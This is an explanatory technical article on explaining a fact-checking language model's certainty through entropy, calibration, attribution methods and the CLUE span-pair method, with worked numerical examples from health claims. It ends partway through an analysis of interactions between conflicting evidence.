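# Explaining a claim-verification model's certainty from key spans of claim and evidence

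## Claim verification and what a model's certainty is

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a set of texts, the evidence passages, supports or refutes a statement, the claim. The decision, called the verdict, is usually one of three labels: supports, refutes, or neutral when the passages do not settle the matter. Fact-checking organisations do this work by hand, which takes time and money, and researchers have tried for more than a decade to automate parts of it. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of over 1,200 research articles and 50 datasets. In many recent systems the verifier is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word.

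Such a model also produces a number for its certainty in its verdict. A small line of research now tries to explain that number in words, by pointing to the parts of the claim and the evidence passages that raise or lower it. To judge those explanations, readers need to know what the number measures, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "certainty".

### From a claim to a verdict

HealthVer, a dataset that Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) presented in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, includes the claim "Vitamin D Lowers Your Risk of COVID-19". The paper shows this claim with two passages from scientific articles. Annotators labelled the first "refutes". It comes from a comparison of 51 countries, in which vitamin D levels did not correlate with either recovery or death. They labelled the second "supports". It comes from a study of who tested positive,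 in which the predicted infection rate was 21.6% among people likely to be deficient in vitamin D and 12.2% among those likely to have enough. Both labels are defensible, partly because the studies measured different outcomes and "risk of COVID-19" can mean the risk of catching the disease or the risk of dying from it.

A verifier takes the claim and both passages as one input, together with an instruction to answer with a label. For every word it might produce next, the model computes a raw score called a logit. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, whose method CLUE writes explanations of a model's certainty, take the logits of the three labels and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

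$$P(y \mid X) = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'})}$$

Here $X$ is the claim with its passages, $z_y$ is the logit of label $y$, and the sum runs over the three labels. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the three probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for the vitamin D claim are 1.81 for supports, 0.22 for refutes and 0 for neutral. Their exponentials are 6.11, 1.25 and 1.00, which sum to 8.36, so the probabilities are 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12. The verdict is the label with the highest probability, here "supports".

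Normalising over three labels discards any probability the model gave to other words. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) includes sample outputs in which the three answer probabilities do not always add up to one. For one claim, the Pythia model's three probabilities total 0.94, and the other 6% presumably went to words that are not answers.

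### Top probability and entropy

The simplest measure of certainty is the top probability, 0.73 in the example. It ignores how the remaining 0.27 is spread. Sun and colleagues use predictive entropy instead, which takes in all three probabilities:

$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\log P(y \mid X)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats, when all three labels are equally likely, so high entropy means low certainty. For the vitamin D example, the three terms are 0.230, 0.285 and 0.254, which sum to 0.77. If the remaining probability of 0.27 were all on one label, the terms would be 0.230, 0.354 and 0 (a label with zero probability adds nothing), and the entropy would be 0.58.

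| Supports | Refutes | Neutral | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The middle rows of the table show a limit of the measure. When a model is divided between "supports" and "refutes", which are opposite verdicts, most readers would probably be more worried than by a little doubt spread across the labels. Yet the entropy is lower than in the top row. It is also the same as when a model is divided between "supports" and "neutral", because the formula does not depend on which label has which probability. Readers therefore cannot tell from the entropy alone whether the passages conflict or just provide too little evidence.

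Evidence can raise or lower entropy, as two of the hand-picked samples printed by Hagström and colleagues show. The first is the false claim that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth. Without evidence, Llama 3.1 8B gave probabilities of 0.69 for "false", 0.17 for "none" and 0.14 for "true". With a passage that placed the headquarters in Copenhagen, the probabilities were 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. By the formula above, entropy fell from 0.83 to 0.48. The second is the claim that Canada's women's national field hockey team plays field hockey. Without evidence, Llama gave "true" a probability of 0.80. With a passage that described the team as also playing football, the probabilities were 0.46 for "true", 0.34 for "false" and 0.20 for "none". Entropy rose from 0.58 to 1.05, close to the maximum, because the passage conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

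### Certainty and calibration

These formulas do not take into account whether the claim is true. Doubling every logit in the vitamin D example raises the top probability from 0.73 to 0.94 and lowers the entropy from 0.77 to 0.28, but the verdict stays the same. Doubling the logits for every claim in a test set would therefore make the model far more certain without increasing the number of correct verdicts.

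Whether a model's confidence matches the chance that its verdict is right is therefore an empirical question. If the match is good, the model is well calibrated, and about 73 of every 100 verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.73 are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) sets a slightly different target, in which the number should match the probability that the evidence supports the claim, so a confident "refutes" gets a low number.

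Certainty measured by entropy is easily confused with confidence that a verdict is correct. In a rating study by Sun and colleagues, the instructions described the certainty score as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct, although entropy alone does not justify that interpretation.

Direct evidence on this kind of certainty in verifiers is limited. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that, on three fact-checking datasets, a score combining the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning had a lower calibration error than the confidence rating the model output when prompted. This result is relative, so it doesn't establish how well calibrated the combined score is.

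Two studies found calibration problems in language models generally. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. But stated confidence differs from a softmax over labels, so these findings apply only loosely to entropy.

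*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is more relevant because it also covers measures computed from a model's probabilities. It ranks a model's answers by confidence and rewrites the least confident share in more tentative language. If low confidence had identified the answers that needed hedging, rewriting some intermediate share should have worked best, but hedging every answer achieved the full gain, which was small. Although the test used models' own answers rather than verdicts on claims, it is a reason not to read a certainty of 0.73 as "right 73% of the time" without checking on the data at hand.

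### Explaining the verdict and explaining the certainty

A verdict explanation describes why the model chose its label. For the vitamin D claim, it might read, "People with low vitamin D tested positive more often, so the evidence supports the claim." A certainty explanation describes why the model is as certain as it is. It might read, "The infection rates agree with the claim, but the 51-country comparison found no link with recovery or death, and this conflict lowers the model's certainty." Someone who reads only the verdict explanation may never learn about the 51-country comparison. Sun and colleagues motivate their work partly with interviews in which professional fact-checkers asked for systems that show how they reach a decision.

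Both examples are made up, and both sound reasonable, which does not make either of them a good explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, separates three standards:

- **Faithfulness** is how well the explanation matches what actually moved the model.
- **Plausibility** is how coherent and sensible the explanation seems to people.
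- **Utility**, or usefulness to a decision, is whether the explanation helps people reach their goal, for instance accepting the model's verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. If deleting the 51-country passage left the model's entropy unchanged, the certainty explanation above would still be plausible but would be unfaithful, because the conflict it describes had no effect. If the entropy depended on a stray word in the claim, a faithful explanation would seem odd to most readers. An explanation that is both faithful and plausible may still be useless to someone who has read the two passages carefully and already noticed the conflict. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm, because it makes the verdict seem more credible than the model's workings justify.

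Evidence that an explanation meets one standard is therefore not evidence that it meets another. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model or its input, while testing plausibility requires asking people what they think of the explanation. Asking people is not enough to test usefulness, which requires comparing the decisions they make with and without the explanation.

### FEVER, HealthVer and DRUID

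Much of the research on these explanations draws on three datasets, and they differ in how much room they leave for conflict.

FEVER, from 2018, is the largest, with about 185,000 claims. According to Hagström and colleagues, annotators made up claims from random Wikipedia sentences, then altered those claims to produce more. The evidence comes mainly from the matching Wikipedia pages. Each item has a short invented claim, one or more encyclopedia sentences, and a label (supports, refutes or not enough information), though Sarrouti and colleagues point out that claims labelled "not enough information" come without any evidence. Because the claims were derived from the evidence, the two can be expected to share words. In Sun's running example from FEVER, the name "Rodney" appears in both claim and evidence and links them.

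To build HealthVer, Sarrouti and colleagues collected 80 questions about COVID-19, searched for them on Bing, and extracted 1,855 claims people had actually made from the results. They took 738 evidence statements from the abstracts of scientific articles. The dataset has 14,330 pairs, each combining a claim of about 19 words with an evidence statement of about 38 words and labelled supports, refutes or neutral. The same claim recurs with different statements, as in the vitamin D case. Many claims contain several facts, and the annotators generously labelled a pair "supports" if the statement supported one of those facts and didn't address the rest.

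Hagström and colleagues built DRUID to look more like the open web. Its 1,329 claims come from seven sources, mostly fact-checking sites, and each claim has up to five snippets of evidence. One snippet is the fact-checkers' summary and the others come from an automated web search. A typical hard case pairs the claim "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala" with a passage about a court case in which Belize and Honduras dispute the islands, which Guatemala also claims. Annotators labelled each relevant snippet on a six-step scale from supports to refutes, with four grades of "insufficient" in between. About half of all snippets fell into those four grades. However, 41% of the snippets come from fact-checking pages, so the answer is easy to find in many items.

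Sun and colleagues chose HealthVer and DRUID for CLUE because these datasets pair claims with multiple passages of evidence, which can disagree with each other. In DRUID, 451 of the 1,329 claims, about a third, have at least one snippet that supports the claim and one that refutes it. Kumar and colleagues hold that contradictory evidence lowers language models' performance. They had a language model sort the evidence for each claim into supporting and refuting and write a justification for each side, then trained a verifier on the result. On the RAW-FC dataset, the best such verifier scored 0.88 on macro-F1, a measure of correct labelling that weighs all labels equally, against 0.66 for the best one trained on the unsorted sentences. The two verifiers were also of different types, so the sorting may not account for the whole gain.

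Conflicting evidence also makes it harder to determine the correct verdict. HealthVer's labels and DRUID's stance labels each apply to a single passage. For the vitamin D claim, one passage is labelled "supports" and the other "refutes", and neither label determines what the verdict on the two together should be. DRUID also includes the fact-checkers' ruling on the claim, which can be used instead. Measuring calibration on such claims requires a rule for what counts as correct, and the result will depend on that rule.

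## How influential spans are found

### Two meanings of "key evidence"

"Key evidence" can mean the words that justify a verdict to a reader or the words that moved the model towards it. For the vitamin D claim, a careful reader would probably underline the two infection rates and the finding about recovery and death. But a verifier might have output "supports" merely because "vitamin D" appears in both the claim and a passage about infection. The infection rates would then justify the verdict without explaining why the model gave it.

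Researchers can find the words that justify a label by having annotators mark them and training a program to reproduce the marks. The program doesn't need access to the verifier, so it would highlight the same words for two verifiers that reached the same verdict for entirely different reasons. Finding the words that influenced a model's output requires access to the model, either to read its internal numbers or to run it repeatedly on altered inputs. Researchers call this attribution, which means assigning each part of the input a share in the model's output.

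The output being explained is nearly always the probability or logit of the verdict label. Many of the same computations would work as well on entropy, though they could identify different words.

### Scoring single words

Most attribution methods start with single tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. A claim with two passages has 95 words at HealthVer's average lengths. The table shows roughly how many times each method would have to run a verifier on that input, assuming each word is one token.

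| Method | What it computes | Runs for 95 words |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale selection | A choice of words, then a verdict from those words alone | 1, after training both parts |
| Deletion | The change in output when one word goes | 96 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | A linear model fitted to many random deletions | Hundreds or thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | A word's average effect over every possible set of other words | About 4 × 10²⁸ |
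| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity to each word, summed along a path from an empty input | Tens to hundreds, each with a backward pass |
| Attention weights | Weights the model computes anyway | 1 |
| Prompted quoting | A written answer about which words mattered | 1 written answer |

Rationale selection builds the explanation into the verifier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. One selects words from the input, with penalties for selecting many words or scattered ones, and the other predicts the label from the selected words. This design guarantees that the predictor receives no unselected words, but the selector processes the whole input and can encode the verdict in its choice of words. If it learned to pick a comma for "supports" and a full stop for "refutes", the predictor could be accurate even though the rationale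 would be useless as an explanation. The approach also replaces the verifier, so it can't explain a model that already exists.

Deletion works on any model. It removes or masks one word, runs the model again and records the change:

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the whole input, such as the probability of "supports", and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without word $i$. The method is easy to understand, but it has two weaknesses. Removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning, so the change in output partly reflects the model's response to a different statement. Deletion also misses evidence that occurs twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two passages report the same infection rates, and the probability of "supports" is 0.40 with neither passage and 0.70 with one or both. Deleting either passage leaves the probability at 0.70, so each gets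 a score of zero, although together they raise it by 0.30.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every order in which the parts could arrive. In the example, the passage that arrives first adds 0.30 and the one that arrives second adds nothing. Each passage comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.15. For a set $F$ of input parts, the general formula is

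$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of adding part $i$ to a set $S$ of other parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before $i$. With 95 words there are 2⁹⁵ sets, too many to compute the formula exactly.

The usual solution is to sample. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, makes many copies of the input with random words missing and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model in which the presence of each word adds a fixed amount to the output, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of fit, with a special weighting that makes the fitted amounts estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP is still slow. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024),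 in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared nine attribution methods and limited themselves to 4,000 inputs from each part of their datasets, mainly because of the Shapley methods, even though their models were the base versions of BERT and BART, which are much smaller than a current verifier.

One remedy for large models is to delete bigger pieces. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes whole sentences at random from the text supplied to a language model, measures how likely the original answer remains, and fits a linear model that gives most sentences a weight of zero. A few dozen runs can be enough, because usually only a few sentences matter. For a claim with two short passages, however, such a method would identify the influential passage but not the influential words within it. Sun also lists work from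 2023 to 2026 that extends attribution to models that write text from left to right and to outputs of several tokens.

Gradients can measure a token's influence without deleting it. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly, and one forward and one backward pass compute it for all tokens at once. This rate can be misleading because it describes the model's behavior at only one point. The probability $p$ of a label changes with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.20 when $p$ is 0.73 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. When a verifier is very certain, all the words can therefore look unimportant because the softmax has flattened out.

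Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients as a cure in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method starts from a blank baseline $x'$, moves in small steps to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. The scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the real input, so an early rise in the output still counts even if the output is flat near the end. The result depends on the baseline, and the intermediate points are not texts the model was trained on.

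Attention weights need no extra computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. In each layer, several components called attention heads do this side by side. A head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the other tokens' value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions:

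$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

It is tempting to read $A_{ij}$ as the influence of $j$ on $i$, and CLUE depends on a version of that reading.

Finally, one can ask the model which words decided its verdict. This requires one generated answer and works even with models available only through a paid service. A program can easily check that the quoted words occur in the input, but this doesn't show that they influenced the verdict. The model produces the quotation by predicting likely text, which need not match the computation behind the verdict. Until someone tests its influence, the quotation is therefore closer to the kind of key evidence that justifies a verdict. Sun and colleagues compare CLUE against a baseline prompt of this kind, which requests the three most influential pairs of spans.

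### From single words to pairs of spans

An explanation of conflict needs to show how words in the claim and evidence are connected. High scores for "lowers" in the claim and "not" in a passage do not show that the two are connected. Some attribution methods therefore score pairs of words. One Shapley variant scores word $i$ only over sets that already contain word $j$, does the same with the roles reversed, and averages the two results. But pairs of single words often mean little by themselves. In Sun's example from FEVER, the span pair "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" is easier to understand than the word pair "USA" and "California".

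Testing every pair of spans by deletion is impractical. The 95-word input has 2,888 pairs of single words from different parts, and about 830,000 pairs of spans if a span can be any sequence of neighbouring words. Sun and colleagues report that computing the entropy once takes 0.364 seconds with Qwen2.5-14B on a single A100 graphics processor. At that speed, with one computation at a time, testing a single claim would take about 35 seconds for deleting each word, about 18 minutes for each pair of words, and three and a half days for each pair of spans.

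*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) avoids this search by turning the attention weights into a network of linked tokens and using an algorithm to find clusters in it. CLUE applies this procedure to three pairs for each claim: the claim and the first passage, the claim and the second passage, and the two passages. Extracting the spans and labelling their relations takes about two seconds in total.

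**Choosing a head.** The procedure uses a single attention head from the model's last layer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues give two reasons. The last layer produces the vector from which the model classifies, and averaging the heads would blur the different relations they capture. They worked with BERT-type models, in which a small linear classifier reads the label off one summary vector. They cut this vector into as many equal blocks as there are heads and treat each block as the work of one head. For the predicted label, they choose the head

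$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(c_{j,i})\,w_{j,i}$$

where $c_{j,i}$ is entry $i$ of block $j$ and $w_{j,i}$ is the classifier's weight for it. In their alternative version, they freeze the model, train a new classifier on a weighted mix of the blocks, and take the head whose block gets the largest weight.

The formula keeps only the sign of each entry, although the logit also depends on the entry's size. A block with one entry of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9 would contribute 0.09 to the logit and score 0.9. A block with one entry of 3 and a weight of 0.2 would contribute 0.60 but score only 0.2, so it would rank lower. Both versions also have a problem with the blocks. In a standard BERT model, layers mix the heads' outputs before they reach the summary vector, so a block of that vector does not correspond neatly to one head.

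The models in the CLUE paper generate text and have no such classifier, so the rule cannot carry over unchanged. The paper says only that this step identifies the last-layer head most important to the *answer*, and cites the earlier work. For a later stage of CLUE, which steers the model's attention during generation, Sun and colleagues instead choose heads by switching each one off in turn and measuring how much the entropy changes.

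The attention weight from token $p$ in one part to token $q$ in the other may differ from the weight from $q$ to $p$, so CLUE takes their mean, $a'_{pq} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{pq} + A_{qp})$. Both weights carry information in BERT, but the models in CLUE process text from left to right, and a token can attend only to tokens before it. Because the claim comes first in the prompt, the weights from claim to evidence are all zero, and the mean is half the weight from evidence to claim. Halving the weights doesn't change the order of the scores within one pair of parts. Scores from different pairs may not be comparable, since a token late in the prompt divides its attention among more earlier tokens.

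**Building the graph and finding communities.** The tokens become the nodes of a graph, and each $a'_{pq}$ becomes the strength of the link between two tokens. The graph is two-sided, or bipartite, because it keeps only links between different parts of the input. The Louvain algorithm, a standard tool for finding groups in large social or biological networks, then looks for sets of tokens with stronger links among themselves than chance would predict. It measures this by modularity:

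$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total strength of all links, $L_c$ is the strength of links inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of its tokens' link strengths, including links that leave the community. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the community if the same tokens were linked at random. Without it, putting every token into one community would always give the highest score.

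Louvain starts with each token in its own community and moves tokens one by one into whichever community raises $Q$ most. When no move raises $Q$ further, it treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

### A worked example

This example shortens the vitamin D claim to the tokens "D", "lowers" and "risk", and the 51-country passage to "D", "not" and "correlated". The link strengths in the table are invented. If the weight from "lowers" to "not" were 0.22 and the weight from "not" to "lowers" were 0.14, their link would have a strength of 0.18.

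| Claim token | "D" | "not" | "correlated" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "D" | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| "lowers" | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| "risk" | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Louvain first pairs each claim token with the token it is most strongly linked to: "D" with "D", "lowers" with "not", and "risk" with "correlated". It then merges the last two pairs, which raises modularity by 0.05 because "lowers" is also strongly linked to "correlated" and "risk" to "not". Adding the "D" pair would lower modularity by 0.33, so the algorithm stops with two communities.

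The first community holds "D" from each side. Its links have a strength of 0.28 and its tokens total 0.68, so it contributes 0.28 − 0.34² = 0.164. The other community holds "lowers", "risk", "not" and "correlated". Its links have a strength of 0.60 and its tokens total 1.32, so it also contributes 0.60 − 0.66² = 0.164. Modularity is therefore 0.33, compared with zero for a single community of all six tokens.

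Neighbouring tokens from the same side of a community form a span, which gives the pairs "D" with "D" and "lowers risk" with "not correlated". If a community has several spans on one side, Ray Choudhury and colleagues pair each of them with every span on the other side.

### Scoring the pairs

It remains to decide which pair matters more, and here the papers differ. Ray Choudhury and colleagues add up the link strengths between the two spans. Sun and colleagues, in the text of the CLUE paper, describe an average over the token pairs, but their printed formula is

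$$a_{wv} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{span}_w|}\sum_{x_p \in \mathrm{span}_w,\; x_q \in \mathrm{span}_w} a'_{pq}$$

The printed sum takes both tokens from the same span, $\mathrm{span}_w$. This must be a slip, because $a'_{pq}$ exists only for tokens from different parts of the input, which leaves nothing to add. The second token should presumably come from $\mathrm{span}_v$. The formula in the earlier comparison of attribution methods by Sun and colleagues takes one token from each side, which supports this correction.

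Correcting the slip still does not give the average that the text describes. For that, the divisor would have to be the number of token pairs, and the CLUE formula divides by the length of one span only. When the spans differ in length, the score then depends on which of them comes first. The 2024 formula divides by the number of tokens in both spans, which is not the average over pairs either. In the worked example, these details change the result:

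| Scoring rule | "D" with "D" | "lowers risk" with "not correlated" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of link strengths | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Sum divided by the tokens in both spans | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CLUE's formula with the slip corrected | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Average over token pairs | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The conflict ranks first under three of the rules, but by a clear margin only under the sum. Under the average, which the CLUE text describes, it ranks below the match between "D" and "D", which shows only that the claim and the passage concern the same vitamin. Averaging favours short spans with one strong link, while summing favours long spans with many weak ones. Neither preference is obviously wrong, but anyone who reimplements CLUE would have to find out which rule the code uses.

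The last selection step is similarly ambiguous. Sun and colleagues write that they rank all the pairs together and keep the top three, but their prompt has one slot for the claim and the first passage, one for the claim and the second passage, and one for the two passages. Selecting one pair for each slot seems safer if the scores are not comparable across parts of the prompt. It also guarantees that a conflict between the passages is included, even if it had little influence.

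Many of the extracted spans are very short or incomplete, whatever the scoring rule. When Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs from HealthVer, 105 contained spans of just two tokens. In 35 pairs, at least one span was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or too vague to interpret, such as "is not". The algorithm gives some reason to expect this, because its graph has no links between tokens on the same side and modularity does not measure whether a phrase is complete. "Vitamin" and "D" therefore end up together only if they have strong links to the same tokens on the other side.

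Ray Choudhury and colleagues show some top-ranked span pairs from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. For a girl in one sentence and a boy in the other, the method found "One tan girl" and "a boy", which they marked as correct. For a family that enjoys the ocean waves and a family at a restaurant, it found "feeling" and "is", which they marked as incorrect because the words are not opposites. But they were judging whether the words justify the prediction, not whether they influenced it. If the model did rely on "feeling" and "is", the method correctly identified the influential spans. The example alone doesn't show whether the method or the model failed.

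### Whether attention shows influence

All of this assumes that large attention weights indicate influence. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, an older design, with one layer of attention on top, and found that the attention weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and deletion scores. They then kept a trained model fixed and looked for other attention weights that would give almost the same prediction. Shuffled weights often did, and so did weights they constructed to be very different from the originals, which they could frequently find. They argued that if quite different weights lead to the same verdict, a heatmap of the original weights does not show why the model reached that verdict.

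In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed. High weights predicted influence somewhat, but noisily, and gradient-based rankings often found the decisive items sooner.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input while the rest of the model stayed frozen, whereas a real model has to produce its weights by one learned rule for all inputs. Training whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention was harder, and success varied by dataset. They also transferred weights to a simpler network as a fixed guide. The original weights helped it more than the adversarial ones did, so they evidently carried information about the task. Finally, they argued that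 a model can have more than one valid explanation, so the existence of another set of weights does not refute the first.

Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. If it means one reasonable account of the prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter have a good case. An explanation of certainty is harder to justify because it includes the claim that a particular conflict *lowered* the model's certainty. Showing that attention weights carry useful information is not enough to support that causal claim.

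Research on transformers adds two more reasons for caution about attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.2 adds 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 adds 0.3. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied how information from different words mixes across layers. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "not" also contains information from many other words, so attention to that position is not simply attention to the word "not". This mixing directly affects CLUE, which reads its weights from the last layer.

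Relying on one head makes the problem worse. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in total. Even the most important head in the last layer could account for only a small part of the verdict, and the conflict that mattered might run through other heads. The direct evidence for the method is also mixed. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked spans from the input changed the model's prediction less than removing spans chosen partly or wholly at random.

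*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the weights of all the attention heads and learns from deletion experiments how much each head should count. The method matches approaches that need many deletions, with a fraction of the computation. This suggests that attention can predict influence quite well once it is calibrated against deletion, and that the poor results come from reading it without calibration. However, the method scores single tokens, so it would need to be extended to cover pairs.

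The span procedure can also use scores other than raw attention, since its graph can be built from any score for pairs of tokens. In their 2024 comparison, Sun and colleagues built it from Shapley values and a method related to integrated gradients. No source of scores was best on every measure. The pairs CLUE currently extracts are best treated as candidates for influence. Checking them by deleting each of the three selected pairs and recomputing the entropy would add only about 1.1 seconds to a process that already takes 17, most of it spent writing the explanation.

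## Why explaining certainty differs from explaining the verdict

The spans that decide a model's verdict need not be the ones that determine its certainty, because a span can change the label without changing the entropy, or the reverse. Recomputing the entropy without CLUE's selected pairs is therefore worth the extra second.

A span can change the model's verdict without changing its certainty. Suppose that without the span the logits are 0 for "supports", 2 for "refutes" and 0 for "neutral", and that the span adds 2 to "supports" and subtracts 2 from "refutes". The span changes the verdict from "refutes" to "supports", but in both cases the winning label has a probability of 0.79 and the other two have 0.11 each, so the entropy stays at 0.666 nats.

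For the reverse case, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.73 to "supports", 0.27 to "refutes" and 0 to "neutral", which gives an entropy of 0.58. A span that moves 0.12 from "refutes" to "neutral" raises the entropy to 0.77. The verdict and its probability stay the same, so any attribution method applied to the probability of "supports" would give the span a score of zero.

This second kind of gap is limited. If the top probability $p$ is at least one half, the entropy can vary by at most $(1-p)\ln 2$ while $p$ stays fixed, which is 0.35 nats at $p = 0.5$, 0.19 at 0.73 and 0.07 at 0.9. For a very confident verdict, the top probability therefore almost completely determines the entropy. The difference matters most for uncertain verdicts, which are presumably the ones people most want explained.

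### How entropy responds to a label's score

The softmax links the labels, so raising one logit changes all the probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then $\partial p_j/\partial z_k = p_j(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k)$, where the bracket is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same label and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of the entropy $H$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\,p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

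The same derivation appears in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), a paper about training language models by reinforcement learning. In *STARE*, which addresses a similar training problem, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the result as $p_k(s_k - H)$, where $s_k = -\log p_k$ is the label's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected it is. The entropy $H$ is the average surprisal, so raising a label's score raises the entropy if the label is more surprising than average and lowers it if the label is less surprising.

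In the vitamin D example, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12, the derivatives are −0.33 for "supports", +0.17 for "refutes" and +0.16 for "neutral". Slightly raising the logit of the leading label makes the model more certain, and slightly raising either of the others makes it less certain. The derivatives sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

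Raising the logit for "refutes" while holding the others fixed always raises the probability of "refutes", but it can raise or lower the entropy, depending on the probabilities produced by the rest of the input. When all three labels are equally likely, the derivative of the entropy with respect to each logit is zero, so a method that used only the entropy's gradient at that point would find no influential spans.

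### Two spans in conflict

Suppose that in the vitamin D case the infection rates add 2 to the logit of "supports", the 51-country finding adds 2 to the logit of "refutes", and "neutral" stays at 0. (The numbers are invented, and simpler than the ones used earlier.)

| Spans present | Supports | Refutes | Neutral | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| Infection rates | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.666 |
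| 51-country finding | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.666 |
| Both | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.885 |

Either span alone makes the model more certain, since it gives the model a reason to prefer one label. The span that arrives second makes it less certain. A Shapley value averages over the two orders of arrival, so each span gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.666 - 1.099) + (0.885 - 0.666)\big] = -0.107$$

By these values, both spans reduce uncertainty on average, and the two values add up to the total change of −0.213. But the model is split evenly between opposite verdicts, so a certainty explanation based on these values would wrongly present the infection rates and the 51-country finding as two reasons for confidence.

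The conflict appears in the interaction term, which measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

$$H_{\text{both}} - H_{\text{rates}} - H_{\text{countries}} + H_{\text{neither}} = 0.885 - 0.666 - 0.666 + 1.099 = +0.653$$

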